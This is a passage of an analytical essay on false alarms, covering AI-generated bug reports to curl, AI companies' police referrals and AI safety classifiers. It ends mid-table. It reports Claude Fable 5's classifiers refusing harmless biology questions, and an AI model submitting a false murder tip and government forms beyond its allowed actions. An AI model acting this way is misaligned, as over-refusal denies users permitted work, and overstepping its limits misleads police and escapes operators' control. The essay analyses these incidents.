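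Checking where a threat will land can also save effort when the threat is real but badly aimed. Defenders in 1944 couldn't reliably tell where a V-2 in flight would land. Modern radar can do this for simple unguided rockets, because they follow a predictable path once their motors burn out.

Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down short-range rockets, uses this method. A military spokesman explained in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* (2012) that it projects where each rocket will land and fires an interceptor only if that is a populated area or another important site. The whole process takes 15 to 30 seconds. The defender can estimate the chance that each rocket will hit something important, rather than relying on the average for all rockets.

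In 2019, militants fired 690 rockets from Gaza in 48 hours, and Iron Dome intercepted 240, according to Israeli military figures in Janes. The military claimed an 86 percent success rate against rockets aimed at urban areas, which implies that about 280 were aimed there, so crews did not need to intercept the other 410.

| Year | Share of arriving rockets that threatened populated areas | Claimed interception rate |
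|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24% | Nearly 90% |
| 2021 | 36% | 95% |
| 2022 | 40% | 97% |

Firing only at rockets that threaten populated areas saves fewer interceptors as the share of such rockets rises. With one interceptor per threatening rocket, the defender would need 24 interceptors for every 100 arriving rockets in 2014 and 40 in 2022, based on the shares in The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*.

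The interception rates don't measure how well the whole country is protected. They may leave out rockets that the system wrongly expects to land in a field and rockets that hit towns with no Iron Dome battery nearby. The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor* describes an independent estimate based on damage claims. After adjustment for differences between the conflicts, there were 4.3 claims per rocket in 2012, similar to earlier fighting, and 1.5 in 2014. This suggests that Iron Dome had little effect in 2012 and intercepted 59 to 75 percent of all threatening rockets in 2014. The official rate could still be correct, since it covers only defended areas.

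The American physicist Theodore Postol went further and argued that the system had saved no lives. He credited Israel's low casualties to its civil defences, according to VINnews. Part of his case was that videos of interceptions didn't show a second explosion from the rocket's warhead. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) replied that the two explosions come a few thousandths of a second apart, too close together for such videos to separate. That answers his argument about the videos but doesn't establish the true interception rate. The damage claims are better evidence because they don't depend on the videos or the military's own count.

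When the interception rate is high, a small error in it makes a large difference to the number of hits. The National Interest's *Rocket Killer* points out that if the rate falls from 90 to 86 percent, the share of threatening rockets that get through rises from 10 to 14 percent, a 40 percent increase in hits.

### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms may also make people less likely to act on real ones, an effect known as crying wolf. If so, a more sensitive detector can leave people less protected. Suppose a siren sounds for 80 of 100 real threats and 80 percent of people take shelter when they hear it, so the average person is protected from 64 threats. A more sensitive setting catches 90 threats, but if the extra false alarms mean that only 70 percent of people take shelter, the average person is protected from 63.

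Much of the research concerns tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather. The odds that someone took protective action were about 18 percent lower where the county's share of false warnings was 10 percentage points higher.

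But people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, and those ratings didn't predict the actual rate in their county or what they did. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who hadn't noticed them, unless they affect behaviour unconsciously. Another difference between the counties could explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution.

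Trainor and colleagues report that Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found 29 to 40 percent more casualties in areas with many false alarms. However, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. Their four surveys covered 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

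LeClerc and Joslyn varied how many false alarms people experienced in a laboratory, which can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. They found that false alarms contributed to people ignoring weather warnings, according to PreventionWeb. Warnings worked best when they included the probability of the event, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. People in a laboratory don't face a real tornado, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is outside the laboratory.

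*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) shows how ignoring warnings can be rational. In its model, an authority receives an imperfect signal of a threat and decides whether to order an evacuation. The person who receives the order leaves only if the chance of a real threat is above their own response threshold.

Suppose evacuating does 1 unit of harm but prevents 10 units if the threat is real, so people leave only when the chance of a real threat is above 10 percent. If 16 of every 100 evacuation orders are for real threats, people obey. If the authority then adds 100 unannounced drills, only 8 percent of orders are for real threats, and everyone stays, even during the 16 real threats. Announcing the drills avoids this because people can tell them apart from other orders. Better detection also helps.

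Disobedience also makes an evacuation order harder for the authority to justify. Suppose the authority counts the same costs and benefits, plus a cost of 0.5 units for giving the order. If everyone obeys, an evacuation is worth ordering when the chance of a threat is above 15 percent. If only half obey, the threshold rises to 20 percent, so a signal that is right 16 percent of the time no longer justifies an order.

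The model assumes that people know how accurate the warnings are, but the tornado surveys suggest they often don't, so real compliance may fall gradually or hardly at all. A defender shouldn't assume the effect will be large, but should record how many people act on each warning, because a drop in compliance could cancel the benefit of a more sensitive detector.

### Deciding in advance when to drop a detector

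Before a detector's first alarm, the city should write down what results would make it keep or drop the detector. If the city waits until the contract is up for renewal, the maker and the critics can each choose the measure that supports their case, as they did with ShotSpotter.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police to find out what share of their workload comes from alarms and what share of alarms are false. The city also needs to set its response threshold. Suppose this is 6 percent, and investigators will examine a random 200 alarms thoroughly. The city could agree on these rules:

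| Real alarms among the 200 | 95% confidence interval for precision | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% to 5% | Stop answering every alarm |
| 10 | 2% to 9% | Continue, and examine more alarms |
| 24 | 8% to 17% | Keep answering |

Investigators won't be able to tell whether some alarms were real or false. The city should count those alarms as real when deciding whether to stop responding, and as false when deciding whether it has good enough evidence to keep responding.

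The city shouldn't automatically switch off a detector that fails this test. If 4 percent of alarms are real, answering all of them falls short of the 6 percent threshold. But a two-minute check with the error rates used earlier would raise precision to 28 percent, which could make the detector well worth keeping. The city should drop it only if it still fails with the best affordable check and a stricter setting.

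The city needs to judge the detector by harm, such as deaths or burglaries, and by how long other callers wait, as well as by precision. Precision alone can mislead because, when responses deter an opponent's real attacks, the remaining alarms may all be decoys. Introducing the detector in randomly chosen districts first would make its effects on harm and waiting times much easier to judge.

The city should have the results before the contract is up for renewal, because a detector that is worth using when it's already paid for may not be worth another year's fee. The city should also agree on what would lead it to bring the detector back, such as a rise in shootings that nobody reports until a victim reaches hospital.

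## AI-generated reports and the people who must check them

A city can charge the owner of a faulty burglar alarm for each wasted visit. It is much harder to charge someone who sends AI-generated reports, because they can send the next one under a new name. Several people may need hours to check a report that took a few minutes to write with AI.

### False reports of flaws in curl

Many software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some run bug bounties, which pay for genuine reports. The best-documented example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *Death by a thousand slops*, project leader Daniel Stenberg (2025) described how bad reports were affecting curl's seven-person security team.

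In the first half of 2025, the curl team received about two reports a week, of which about 5 percent were genuine. Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours. The team therefore spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each real flaw it learned of. Stenberg works on curl full time and could lose three hours and still get other things done, but some colleagues had only about three hours a week for the project, and a single false report could use up all of that time.

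About 20 percent of the reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless AI-written text. Assuming none of these reports were genuine, removing them all would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5 to about 6 percent. Many other bad reports looked human-written, though Stenberg often suspected that AI had helped with those too.

### When the reports become accurate

By spring 2026 the false reports to curl had almost stopped, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 percent were confirmed as vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), a share at least as high as in 2024. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes a May post in which Stenberg reported more than one submission a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities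 in 2026 by November. Its bug bounty had found the same number between 2019 and July 2025.

More accurate reports can mean more work, because someone has to fix the genuine flaws:

hours of work = reports × (hours to check + share genuine × hours to fix)

Suppose a project receives ten reports a week, and each takes two hours to check and, if genuine, six hours to fix.

| Share genuine | Hours checking | Hours fixing | Total | Hours saved if no false reports arrived |
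|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 3 | 23 | 19 |
| 90% | 20 | 54 | 74 | 2 |

A good filter for false reports, such as the two-stage check, would remove most of the work in the first row but almost none in the second. A team with 60 hours a week could easily handle the inaccurate reports, but with the accurate ones it would fall another 14 hours behind each week, leaving about two more flaws unfixed.

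### A month without reports

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, reports that the team used the time to review changes that contributors had been waiting to add, return to neglected parts of the code, and fill gaps in the documentation. This is the most direct evidence of the work that vulnerability reports had displaced, but it is one person's description and doesn't include the hours spent on each task.

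They are hard to get from the project's public records. The 70-day release cycle that included the break averaged 7.5 code changes a day, compared with about 10 over the previous year. But the maintainers also took holidays in July, so the lower rate doesn't show that the reports had displaced no other work. A better test would compare how long ordinary contributions waited for review in weeks with many vulnerability reports and in weeks with few.

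Stenberg knew of no attack that resulted from the pause, but said it was too early to be sure. In October the team had 22 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. If someone had tried to report that flaw on 1 July, they would have had to wait a month.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began Project Glasswing. The project let selected organisations use Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It published these figures in May.

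| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate, all severities | 23,019 |
| Model's estimate, high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| High or critical estimates that outside firms had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those, genuine | 1,587 |
| Of those, genuine and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, all severities | 1,596 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 |

The outside firms found that 91 percent of the flaws they checked were genuine, but maintainers had fixed only 6 percent of those reported to them. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that too few people are available to check and report flaws and to write and distribute fixes. Anthropic had reported only about 7 percent of the model's estimated total, so many of the flaws had not yet reached the maintainers.

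Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Some delay is normal, since the project was less than two months old and maintainers often hold a fix until the next release. But without knowing when each report went out, outsiders can't tell which flaws were about to be fixed and which ones maintainers thought too minor to fix.

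Anthropic also projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove to be high or critical. This assumes that the 1,752 already checked were typical. If the firms started with the clearest cases, the projection is too high.

A scan that finds few flaws is weak evidence that few remain. Mythos found one flaw in curl in early May. Other people then looked for more, and a later release fixed a record 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

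In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects at their maintainers' request, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed 5. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 weren't bugs at all, and 1 was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The reports' precision was therefore 11 percent for vulnerabilities and 91 percent for anything worth correcting. The 11 percent is low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability. It also isn't directly comparable to the outside firms' 91 percent, which covered flaws the model had rated serious, because Anthropic's own analysis had rated 44 of these 45 as low severity.

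### Which real flaw to fix first

A team with more real flaws than it has time to fix can rank them by the value of each fix per hour of work, as the police sergeant ranked the waiting jobs. In this invented example, the value of a fix is the chance that the flaw causes harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

| Problem | Chance of harm | Harm | Hours to fix | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
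| Flaw in a feature that most users rely on | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Ordinary bug that users meet every day | 100% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Flaw that needs an odd combination of settings | 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.25 |

Fixing the second problem does eight times as much good per hour as fixing the third, even though only the third is a genuine vulnerability. Stenberg reports that many of the flaws AI finds in curl are like the third, because they depend on sequences of options that no real application is likely to use.

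Maintainers can't ignore them, however. Genuine vulnerabilities receive a public identifier called a CVE, and if curl refused to issue one, someone else could on appeal. Publishing a fix also creates work, because researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes in nearby code. And a low ranking can become outdated, since attackers have the same tools and may find a flaw while it waits in the queue.

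The most serious flaws are fairly easy to pick out. Curl rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and over the last few years its team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions were below high. The flaw that brought the October release forward was the first rated high since 2023. A team that handled reports in order of arrival could easily have left it waiting behind twenty less serious ones.

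### Remedies tried in 2025 and 2026

| Remedy | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking reporters to declare AI use | Worked for three or four reports | People stopped admitting it |
| Bans and reputation scores | Little effect | A new account takes minutes to open |
| Ending the bounty | False reports to curl nearly stopped soon afterwards | Experts lose their pay too |
| Asking for a working demonstration | Most AI-assisted reports now have one | A demonstration may not matter to any real user |
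| Sorting reports with AI | No measured saving of maintainers' time | AI judges severity poorly |
| Handling minor flaws in public | Curl began on 26 October 2026 | Attackers can read about flaws sooner |

LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that curl's early attempts to deter bad reports included publicly shaming the people who sent them, which helped somewhat but not enough. Stenberg also considered making false reports expensive by charging a fee that would be refunded if the report was good. But he thought a fee was hostile for an open project, and nobody had a system for handling the money.

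Curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The bounty had paid out just over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack, or little more than $1,100 each. That was a low price per vulnerability, but it excludes the hours maintainers spent rejecting the other reports.

It isn't clear how much ending the payments helped, because AI models were improving at the same time. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used open-source projects, saw the same change from bad reports to too many good ones. That suggests better models caused much of the change. But ITPro reports that Google paused its open-source bounty because of automated submissions, most of them invalid, so money may still attract people who don't check what their AI writes.

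Requiring a working demonstration used to filter out reporters who hadn't understood the code, but they can now produce one with a prompt or two. A demonstration still helps maintainers by showing that the software misbehaves, which was once slow to establish, but it can't show that anyone would ever use the software that way. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with demonstrations, and 36 were only ordinary bugs.

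In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) announced that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, backed giving maintainers the same AI as the people reporting flaws. The results at curl were mixed. OSS Scanner suggested fixes for several of its findings, and some were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them. AI that could judge severity well would save more time than AI that finds more flaws, but Stenberg thinks AI is still bad at this, as are human reporters.

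Handling minor flaws in public lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the total. The risk of disclosing them seems acceptable when they could do little damage, especially since attackers can find many of them anyway.

### Reports that investigators can't use

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, where the public and internet companies report suspected child sexual exploitation, and passes the reports to police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. About 1.5 million of them had some connection with generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

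Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of those 1.5 million reports, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. The reports may still be accurate, since a company can correctly identify an illegal image without knowing who made or shared it. But such a report gives police no one to look for, so responding to it doesn't protect anyone.

More than 200,000 other reports mentioned AI without enough detail to show how someone had used it, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI*. Companies also leave much of the sorting to NCMEC, whose staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies labelled about 11,000, although they could have done so on the reporting form for most of that time. Police need the label to help them judge whether a picture may show a real child who is still in danger.

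If staff spent one minute on each of Amazon's reports, the work would take more than 18,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. The true figure may be far lower, since NCMEC could set aside a batch from one sender almost immediately. Unusable reports take much more time when mixed in with usable ones. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee has been investigating eight companies that sent about 17 million reports, many without the details investigators needed.

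The number of reports can exceed the number of cases. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The company says this total includes follow-up reports and that it may send several reports about the same user or image.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how long police spend on unusable reports or which investigations wait as a result. Police forces could produce one by recording how many days pass before they act on urgent reports, then comparing months when many unusable reports arrived with months when few did. Until someone does this, a company has little reason to send fewer unusable reports, because it does almost none of the checking.

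### When AI companies call the police

OpenAI also looks for users who may be planning violence. Software flags a conversation, a team of people reviews it, and in serious cases the company contacts the police. In 2025 its standard for doing so was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder. It typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

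OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would refer at least 27 times as many cases a year as before. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. Without knowing how many referrals police confirmed, outsiders can't set a lower limit on precision, which they could do for gunshot sensors. The increase could come from a lower threshold, better detection or more people using ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

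A few cases are public. The first row of the table comes from IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* describes the California case, which is an allegation in a lawsuit. Mint describes the other three.

| User | OpenAI's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
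| Man in Florida who described killing his ex-girlfriend | Told the FBI | Pleaded guilty to stalking, threats and a related charge |
| Student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting | Told police | Not reported |
| Teenager in Texas who role-played shooting classmates | Did not tell police | No known violence |
| User in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who described gun violence | Closed the account in June 2025 | Accused of killing eight people in February 2026 |
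| Man in California with a chat titled "Violence list expansion" | Restored the account after human review | Charged with bomb threats and assault |

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. They became public because of an arrest, a killing, a lawsuit or an argument among OpenAI's staff, and nobody outside the company knows how many other users it flagged and left alone without anything happening.

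In the Florida case, police checked the referral by visiting the woman, who had saved the man's messages, and comparing those messages with what he had written to ChatGPT, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). They arrested him about six days after the FBI passed on the chats. Police would have had much less evidence to compare with the chats if he had threatened a stranger and sent no messages.

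Staff who reviewed the Texas and Tumbler Ridge conversations found both alarming, but only one of the two users is known to have later killed anyone. The case for referring both to the police depends on how much good a visit would have done. In Tumbler Ridge, officers would have visited about eight months before the shooting and might have found nothing they could act on. But even a small chance of saving eight lives would have justified many hours of police work.

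The 200 referrals probably displace little police work. If each took 50 officer-hours, together they would take 10,000 hours a quarter, the work of about 22 full-time officers. American police spend far more time on burglar alarms. The harm to people who are wrongly referred is a stronger argument against referring more people. OpenAI's staff raised concerns about users' privacy and about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

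If OpenAI referred everyone its software flagged to the police, they would spend a lot of time on false alarms. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that they talk about violence in fiction, history and politics. Suppose 100 of 500 million users are planning an attack, and the software flags 90 of them along with 1 in 100,000 of the rest. Fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 5,090 alarms would be real. Investigating them all, at 50 hours each, would take about 250,000 hours. Human review reduces the number of referrals, but a reviewer can also dismiss a real threat, as may have happened in California.

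Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, and the province of British Columbia also sued in September 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. The company has announced limits on what ChatGPT will tell people about weapons and past attacks, and says it would now refer the user in that case to police. Because a missed case can expose the company to lawsuits, while police and wrongly referred users bear most of the burden of a false referral, it may end up referring more people than it should.

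### The false tip in Philadelphia

AI can also send police a false report that nobody intended. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked police to get in touch.

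The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, so it took almost no time away from other work. Police didn't explain why it went there, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, and it would be unwise to count on the next false tip going to spam too. The message was vague, but honest witnesses can also be vague, and a filter strict enough to reject every tip like it would probably reject some of their tips as well.

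Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable". If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent those eleven weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Preventing such a report usually takes less work than checking it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't forbidden submitting forms. Adding that rule would take one sentence, whereas a filter would have to work on every police website the model might visit. The rule might not be enough, though. Anthropic also disclosed that a model submitted forms on a government website when it was supposed to stop before that step.

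## Dividing AI safety effort among uncertain threats

Police can look up how many gunshot alerts led to evidence of a shooting, but no such records exist for a threat that has not yet happened, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a new virus. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing it has to guess its probability.

### The evidence dilemma

AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the problem this creates for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society open to serious harm.

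Suppose a company could build a safeguard in a year at a cost of 10 units. There is a 20 percent chance that it will turn out to be necessary, and the company will know for certain in a year. If the company waits and the safeguard proves necessary, there will be a year without protection while it builds one. Building now is better when:

chance it is needed × harm during the gap > chance it isn't needed × cost of building it for nothing

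Here the harm during the gap would have to exceed 40 units to justify the safeguard, because 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10. If the company couldn't remove an unnecessary safeguard for five years, at 10 units a year, the harm would have to exceed 200. A safeguard that is easy to remove is therefore much easier to justify before the evidence arrives. If the evidence would arrive a year before any harm could begin, the company could wait without leaving a gap.

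### Two threats and one budget

Suppose a funder has one budget for two threats. Threat A is well understood and has an expected harm of 1 unit. Threat B would do 1,000 units of harm, but its probability could be from 0.1 to 5 percent, so its expected harm is between 1 and 50 units.

Assume that each doubling of the effort on a threat prevents another 10 percent of its expected harm. Returns then follow the logarithm of effort. (This can only hold over a limited range, since ten doublings would prevent all the harm.) The good done by an extra hour is proportional to the threat's expected harm divided by the effort already spent on it. The best split makes this equal for both threats:

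best share for B = expected harm of B / (expected harm of A + expected harm of B)

The best share is 50 percent if B's probability is 0.1 percent, and about 98 percent (50/51) if it is 5 percent.

Moving from an equal split to 98 percent for B almost doubles the effort on B and cuts the effort on A by about 96 percent. If B's probability is 5 percent, the move prevents 4.86 more units of harm from B and 0.47 fewer from A, so keeping the equal split results in 4.39 more units of harm. If B's probability is 0.1 percent, the move prevents only 0.10 more units from B and 0.47 fewer from A, so moving results in 0.37 more units of harm.

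| Share of effort on B | Loss if B's probability is 0.1% | Loss if it is 1% | Loss if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.62 | 4.39 |
| 93% | 0.19 | Under 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0 |

Guessing too low can do about 12 times as much harm as guessing too high, but guessing too high wastes more of the budget. If the probability is 0.1 percent, a funder who knew this would need only 28 percent of the budget to do as well as the split that puts 98 percent into B. If it is 5 percent, they would need 55 percent of the budget to do as well as the equal split. To limit the worst loss, a funder should put about 93 percent into B.

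These results depend on invented probabilities. A funder who considers every value from 0.1 to 5 percent equally likely should use the average, 2.55 percent, and give B 96 percent of the effort. A funder who instead gives equal weight to each doubling of the probability should use an average of about 1.25 percent and give B 93 percent. No record of past disasters could show which funder was right, and their answers are close only because both accept the same range. If B's probability were 0.001 percent, its best share would be 1 percent.

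The assumed returns matter too.

| How returns to effort diminish | Best share for B at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Any split | 100% | 100% |
| Harm prevented rises with the square root of effort | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Harm prevented rises with the logarithm of effort | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| Remaining harm is inversely proportional to effort | 50% | 76% | 88% |

All four rows assume that effort works equally well against both threats. This assumption is doubtful for a threat nobody has seen, because researchers can't easily test whether a defence works. If each doubling of effort prevented only 1 percent of B's expected harm instead of 10 percent, the best share for B under logarithmic returns would range from 9 to 83 percent. A funder who argues only about probabilities could therefore miss an equally large source of error.

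### Defences that work against many threats

One way to rely less on these guesses is to spend on defences that help against several threats. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, if software maintainers can fix flaws quickly, their users are safer whether a criminal, a government or an AI agent finds the next one.

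Suppose the funder can also spend on resilience, and each doubling of that spending prevents 3 percent of the expected harm from both threats. The best share for resilience is then 23 percent (0.3/1.3), whatever the probability of B. A higher probability of B makes resilience more valuable, but it raises the combined value of the work aimed at A and B by the same proportion. The funder still has to guess how to divide the other 77 percent between A and B.

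This only works if resilience also helps against B. Backup systems and quick repairs may do little against a disaster that leaves nobody to make the repairs. If resilience reduced only the harm from A, its best share would be 13 percent when B's probability is 0.1 percent and less than 1 percent when that probability is 5 percent. So the case for resilience is stronger for people who expect AI to cause many recoverable disasters than for those who mainly fear extinction.

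### Work for an early or a late arrival

A funder also has to decide when the work should be done. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work earlier and on risks that might arrive early, because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem later. Cotton-Barratt concludes that scenarios in which advanced AI comes soon might need more work than they get, even if they are relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to address them later.

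Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous kind of AI arrives in five years and a 90 percent chance that it arrives in twenty. By the early date, researchers will have done 100 person-years of relevant work, and by the late date 2,000. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more person-year is proportional to:

early arrival: 0.10 / 100 = 0.001

late arrival: 0.90 / 2,000 = 0.00045

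Work aimed at early arrival is worth more than twice as much as work aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival is only one-ninth as likely. The two would be equal in value if the chance of early arrival were just under 5 percent.

The argument is weaker when work takes a long time to produce results. Training new researchers does little against a threat that arrives before they graduate, but could greatly increase the work done over twenty years. Early researchers may also study the wrong problem because they don't know what the dangerous systems will look like. A funder can partly avoid both difficulties by choosing early work that would still be useful if the threat came late.

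### Stronger safeguards before proof

AI companies have already had to act on uncertain warnings. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. According to a briefing by the think tank BISI on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

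Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model had not needed the protections, but the company began preparing them because later models might. In terms of the evidence dilemma, preparing early made it less likely that a dangerous model would be delayed until its safeguards were ready, or released without them. The protections included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights (the numbers that contain its abilities). Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it might remove the protections if the model proved not to need them.

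More than a year later, Anthropic still couldn't settle a similar question about a much stronger model. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, but says it is difficult to be fully confident about this. Anthropic concludes that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, but with much less certainty than before.

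The strongest evidence on new weapons was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, planned how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three with a specialist. This suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, but six teams is a very small sample, and planning a defence on paper differs from making a weapon. If this is the best evidence available, a company that waits for proof may not act until someone has caused harm.

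### How often Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless requests

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with much broader classifiers. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and described them as "still stricter than would be ideal".

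The 5 percent figure includes all alarms, true and false, but for a rare threat it is almost the same as the false-positive rate. If 1 session in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifiers caught it, a 5 percent alarm rate would mean 499 false alarms for each true one. The false-positive rate would be 4.99 percent and the precision 0.2 percent.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

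| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36 percent means little because it depends on how many questions the tester took from each subject. The high-school biology result is informative even with only 15 questions, since it would be very unlikely if the true rate were much below 80 percent. It also fits with Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

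*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that other testers found rates that varied just as widely. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8 percent of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from another testing firm, Vals AI. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported on customers whose harmless prompts were refused, but such complaints don't show how often these errors happened.

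The count of false positives also depends on what Anthropic intends the classifiers to block, because the company calls an alarm false when a classifier stops any other use. A scientist doing legitimate drug research may ask for something that could also help make a weapon. Anthropic blocks such requests on purpose, so it doesn't count the alarm as false, even though the scientist is no threat.

### What the false alarms cost users

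A false alarm usually does less harm if a weaker model answers than if no model does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted them as failures. Users of Anthropic's apps get the weaker model automatically, but developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

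Using the weaker model also lowers the quality of answers, and comparing benchmark scores with and without the safeguards can reveal this loss. The benchmark tasks presumably don't come from real attackers, so any drop in the score is a loss with no benefit.

| Coding test | Fewer safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|
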